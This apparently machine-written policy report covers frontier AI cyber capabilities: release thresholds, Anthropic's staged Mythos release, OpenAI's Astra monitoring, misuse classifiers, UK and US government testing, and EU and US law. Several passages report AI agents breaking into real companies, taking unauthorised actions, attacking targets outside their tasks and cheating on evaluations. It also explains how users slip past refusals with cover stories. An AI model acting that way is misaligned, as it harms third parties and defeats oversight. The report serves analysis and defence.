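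Suppose a model is given the source code of a widely used cryptographic library and a one-line request, and it returns a forged certificate that ordinary programs accept. The table shows how this result would probably count under AI companies' capability limits.

| Threshold | What the company does when a model reaches it | Would the forgery be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Holds back release until safeguards are adequate | Probably, if the model can do it reliably |
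| OpenAI, Critical | Also requires safeguards during development | Not by itself |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Requires a safety case before release | Probably not by itself |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Has set no cyber threshold | No |

OpenAI's High level fits the case best, because the model has automated both finding and exploiting a serious flaw. OpenAI would still want to know how often the model succeeds, since one forgery in a thousand runs would help attackers much less than one in five. The Critical level requires success against many hardened systems, and a single library counts as only one, however many devices contain it. Google's threshold depends on expected harm. An attacker with a forged certificate usually still has to intercept a victim's connection, so severe harm from one forgery is unlikely. If the same model could forge certificates against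 several major libraries, Google would struggle to argue that it was below the threshold.

Anthropic could still restrict the model, because its policy leaves the company free to hold back models in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's staged release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It promised these partners and later participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

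Anthropic meant the restriction to last until it had better safeguards. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Six days later it reported "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In the meantime it added 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries to Glasswing. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

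On 9 June, about two months after wolfSSL's patch, Anthropic announced the public release of Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that Mythos Preview's early users did not face. Anthropic has since sold its best models in two versions. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes them as the same model, with looser safeguards for vetted users in the Mythos version. Version 5.2 of both came out on 9 November.

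By the end of that month, Anthropic had again paused the general release of new frontier models, with no announced end date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on 30 November that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and the Associated Press both report that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) seems to apply that six-week figure to the release by mistake.

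A critic at the blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. He does believe there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has also invited outside evaluators, including METR, to work inside the company with "employee-like access", which could make similar claims easier to verify in the future.

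### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI then required its highest level of security for all work with the model, and many training and testing jobs had to stop until engineers had moved them to better isolated machines.

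OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. If a detector finds something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

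On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, which its framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The July breach of Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that the Critical level is set in the right place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model other than Astra. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, so the model that OpenAI's agents used to break into another company was one for which the framework did not yet require safeguards during development. OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework to cover training as well as release.

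Google's rules have a similar gap. Its safeguards against cyber misuse apply only to releases outside the company, although it has separate rules for models that might undermine human control. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No outside user was involved, so checks on customers would not have prevented the break-ins.

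A company may also delay a release because of a model's behaviour rather than its capability. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised actions by the model.

### How the safeguards work

As a first safeguard against misuse by customers, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one to break into a named company's network. Users can sometimes get around this training with a cover story or by dividing the task into harmless-looking pieces, so companies add classifiers. These separate programs check requests and answers, and can block an exchange even if the model would have complied.

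Anthropic's classifiers distinguish two categories of use, according to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme for verified users. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have almost no legitimate purpose, and Anthropic blocks them by default. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, are also part of normal security work. Anthropic blocks these for ordinary customers but can lift the block for verified users.

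Since October, verified users have had three levels of access, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Malware analysis, investigating incidents, analysing and validating flaws |
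| Red Team Access | Internal and government attack-simulation teams, security testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, reviewed together with the US government | The fewest blocks |

To compare the tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that each require a cyberattack in several stages, with five attempts at each. Without verification, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

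These results show that the blocks make a large difference to what a customer can get from the same model. They are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, since Help Net Security mentions no attempts to disguise the requests. An attacker can also try again. If a disguised request gets past the classifiers only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

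$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Classifiers work much better if the company also notices repeated attempts to get past them and closes the account early. That takes monitoring over time, so Anthropic generally requires verified users to let it retain their data. Some companies refuse to send confidential code to a service that stores it. Anthropic has made exceptions for certain organisations and planned a system that would keep the data on a customer's own cloud infrastructure.

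Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic requires a government ID and a live selfie for certain features, and that OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could still get past these checks.

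### The maintainer and the attacker

To test a fix, a wolfSSL developer might ask a model for a certificate that an unpatched version would wrongly accept. An attacker who wants to impersonate a manufacturer's server could send the same request, and the certificate would be just as useful to them. No classifier can tell these users apart by the text alone.

Anthropic lets all customers look for flaws in source code they own. Checking ownership helps with a company's private software, because outsiders usually don't have the code. But anyone can download an open-source library and claim to maintain it, so an AI company has to verify that the person is a maintainer, perhaps by checking that they control the project's official account.

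The main argument for letting verified defenders build exploits is that an exploit shows how serious a flaw is, as in the FreeBSD case, and so helps maintainers prioritize reports. A device manufacturer may be more willing to pay for an urgent update after seeing its own product accept a forged certificate. Rerunning the exploit after the fix also helps confirm that the flaw is gone.

But any exploit that someone builds can leak, as Calif's PHP video did. Wider access also gives criminals more accounts to steal. And defenders can often fix vulnerabilities without a complete exploit, as wolfSSL did with its nonce and authentication-tag flaws.

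When certificate validation is missing a check, a working exploit is probably more useful for showing how urgent the update is than for writing the patch. A few trusted people could build the exploit and share the result with manufacturers without handing over the forged certificate. This favours verified access over a complete ban or open access. Defense Access is the obvious tier for a library's maintainers, and it covers validating flaws, but it isn't clear whether the classifiers would let them build the complete forgery.

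### How much time restricted access buys

Restrictions on a company's own service don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. At that lag, open-weight models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, would have become available between early August and early November.

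The gap may be longer for building exploits, since only closed models succeeded in Hacktron's PHP test. But an open model came close to the top in BB Arena's tests, so the gap depends a lot on the task. Amodei's estimate is somewhat longer than the Institute's. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he says that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

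Restricted access only gives defenders more time, but they can do a lot in a few months. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Most of the benefit depends on how many of these they fixed, and open-source maintainers, at least, have patched flaws much more slowly than Anthropic has found them.

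Browser makers and cloud companies gain the most from such a delay, because they can find a flaw, fix it and update their users within weeks. The owner of a factory controller that contains wolfSSL benefits much less. The controller may still be unpatched after seven months, and by then an attacker could have both the published patch and an open model to help exploit the flaw. The delay still helped wolfSSL itself, because Mythos Preview found the certificate flaw and wolfSSL released the patch before most attackers could have used a comparable model to search for it.

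Delaying a release can also shrink a company's lead over its rivals. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A company under pressure from rivals or shareholders may not want to accept that loss every time.

### Large firms and small maintainers

AI companies that control access to their models also influence who can compete in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic's launch partners for Glasswing were mostly very large corporations. Volunteers who maintain small certificate parsers had to apply separately or wait for Anthropic to scan their projects, although a flaw in one such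 parser could end up in thousands of products.

Anthropic's best reply is that large partners protect many other people's software as well as their own. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, it fixes it for billions of users. Starting with a few organisations also made it easier to prevent leaks. A project can benefit without having its own access, as wolfSSL did when Anthropic and Calif used Mythos Preview on its behalf.

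Anthropic has given small projects more help over time. At the launch it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it created a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.

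These measures address only part of the objection. Credits pay for more searches, but most maintainers lack the time to check the results and write fixes. The tiers still favour established organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is open only to paying customers, individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, and a talented newcomer with no record of reported flaws may not qualify even for the lowest tier. The US government is involved in each top-tier review, which could deter or exclude some foreign organisations that maintain equally important systems.

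Giving everyone access to the strongest tools would not solve this, because a criminal group working full time would gain more from them than a volunteer with an hour a week. Small maintainers would probably benefit more from verified findings, tested patches and payment for their review time. Anthropic already provides some verified findings and tested patches.

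## Government testing and legal duties

Governments now test some of the models that AI companies assess against their own cyber thresholds, mostly with the developers' consent. The law also imposes duties to publish safety plans, report serious harm and fix flaws in products, but it treats an exploit that a model builds in a laboratory very differently from one that a criminal uses.

### The UK's simulated networks

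The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. No UK law requires companies to give AISI access before release. Companies that give it early access can switch off a model's safeguards for the test.

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from a first survey of the network to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

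AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, while GPT-5.5 finished 3. The earlier version of Mythos Preview also finished 3, but with so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's results on a second network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of progress. It finished 3 of 10 attempts on that network, which includes industrial equipment and which no model had completed before.

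These results are only weak evidence about certificate forgery. In "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to a badly defended network and has to move between machines along a route that AISI left open. Forging a certificate instead requires finding a check that a single library's developers omitted by accident. The network test is more relevant to using a forged certificate, because an attacker who controls an office's network can redirect its connections to an impostor's server. A model that is good at both tasks would be considerably more dangerous than one that is good at only one.

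On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network, which has much stronger defences and no planned route through it. The agent has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator of the research department's systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 per run.

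Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis and cryptography. This is closer to building a forgery than anything in "The Last Ones". But a mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

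According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. In July, AISI and its US counterpart assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. Such tests come too late to prevent the model's release, but defenders can still use the results to judge how much time they have.

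Government tests carry their own risks. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, its agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour before the model's public release, using other language models to simulate the whole environment so that the agent's actions could have no real effects. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read the transcripts before trusting a score.

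### The US centre and the classified benchmark

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does similar work in the United States. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI test models before release. They also cover assessments after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

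The public learns little from these tests. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others hope the link to the White House will bring it more money and influence.

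A second US scheme specifically covers hacking ability. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they also had to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or permission to release a model.

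The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That doesn't justify hiding the rules for participation or the general kinds of attack the benchmark covers. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether forging certificates would earn a model any points.

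The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the director of the NSA both help set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies, though they do depend on the government.

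### What model developers have to do

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws on frontier models. It has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can also demand information and test a model itself. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

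The Act leaves most of the details to a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code's description of cyber offence includes automated discovery of flaws and exploit generation. Anthropic therefore has to assess this risk for the EU even though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to justify the decision in a report to the AI Office when they release the model.

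California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also summarize for the state, normally every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company. This last duty matters for exploit building because a model can be dangerous long before any customer can use it, as the breach of Hugging Face demonstrated.

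California's definition of a catastrophic risk is narrow, however. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal forge certificates might therefore fall outside the definition even if the theft were enormous.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, so developers have to follow rules in at least three states.

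Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could usefully check whether a company follows its own cyber rules, but the accord doesn't make those rules stricter.

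### What makers of software and devices have to do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those from foreign companies. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties start, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must fix new flaws without delay for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also keep a list of each product's components, which would show them whether a device contains wolfSSL.

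Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users.

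A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission. An exploit that researchers build on their own machines doesn't count, so coordinated disclosure can continue as before. Even so, dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that early reporting would give governments, and anyone who broke into their systems, a list of unpatched flaws. The final law lets the national team delay passing on a report in some cases, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

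The Act doesn't apply to volunteers who publish open-source code without making a business of it. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use are "stewards", which have lighter duties. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. A company that sells an open-source library is an ordinary manufacturer. This almost certainly includes wolfSSL, which sells commercial licences for its library.

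Device makers remain responsible for the free components they use, which is sensible because volunteers have no control over the products that contain their code. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will also have to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

### One forged certificate, several reporting duties

Suppose an AI company's researchers ask their new model to attack a widely used library, and the model builds a working certificate forgery. The library's maintainers don't know about the flaw. None of the laws in the table requires an incident report at this stage, because nobody has been harmed.

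| Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, under the EU code | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Model developer, California | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Model developer, New York (from 2027) | A safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
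| Company that sells the library in the EU | Active exploitation of the flaw in its library | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix |
| Device maker that sells in the EU | Active exploitation of the flaw in its device | The same | The same |

If the AI company released the model in the EU, it would have to discuss the result in its report to the AI Office. In the United States it could inform the government voluntarily. But none of these laws requires it to tell the library's maintainers, the only people who can fix the code for everyone. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform maintainers won't apply to a company that only tests a library without putting it in a product. Anthropic reported the wolfSSL flaw under its own disclosure policy, and another company could legally have kept it secret.

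Suppose a criminal independently finds the flaw and uses a forged certificate to rob customers of a banking app. The company that sells the library receives reliable evidence of this at 9:00 on a Monday. Its early warning is due by 9:00 on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. If it releases a patch on Friday, the final report is due two weeks later. Each device maker has its own deadlines, which start when it learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its product.

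The AI company has to report the theft only if its model was involved and the company finds out. Under the EU code, it would probably have five days to report if the theft counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, it would probably not have to report, because the loss would be too small and a person directed the attack.

Reporting deadlines also do little good if nobody notices the attack, and a successful forgery leaves few traces. Even if somebody notices, the owner of an old device may not get a patch. The duty to report covers products already on the market, but the duty to fix flaws covers only those sold from December 2027, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies an older one. The duty to fix flaws will therefore never apply to many devices that contain vulnerable versions of wolfSSL.

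### Proposals for new rules

Mandatory testing before release would prevent companies from opting out and make it harder for the least careful company to set the standard for its rivals. Its main weakness is that a test measures only one version of a model at one token limit. AISI found that performance on its networks kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and that a newer version of the same model could do more. A regulator would therefore need the power to repeat tests after major updates. Models can also do damage inside the company before release, so the rule would have to cover internal use.

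Governments could also run exploit tests, including for certificate forgery, which no public benchmark covers. A national laboratory could receive newly reported flaws from maintainers and test models on them before publication, so that no model could have read the answer. There would be few flaws to test, though. If a model failed on all 20 in a set, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The laboratory would also hold a valuable collection of unpatched flaws. If it belonged to an agency that also breaks into foreign systems, maintainers might refuse to contribute, which is a good argument for the federation's independent assessors.

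Public funding for maintainers would help whether the next forgery came from an AI model or a person. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds open-source work and has supported both curl and PHP. A government could pay for cryptographic libraries to have reviewers, tests of their certificate checks and people to sort through AI-generated reports. This is cheap compared with testing models and doesn't require any AI company's cooperation. But grants don't guarantee quick fixes, as PHP's security team still took 71 days to fix its flaws in 2026.

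None of these proposals would have helped the owner of an old router that contains wolfSSL much. To help that owner, a government would have to extend the duty to provide patches to devices already in use, at least for critical flaws. Some manufacturers no longer exist, and others would object that they set their prices without this cost. A more modest rule could require manufacturers to announce which of their older products contain a critically flawed library, so that owners could at least replace or disconnect them.
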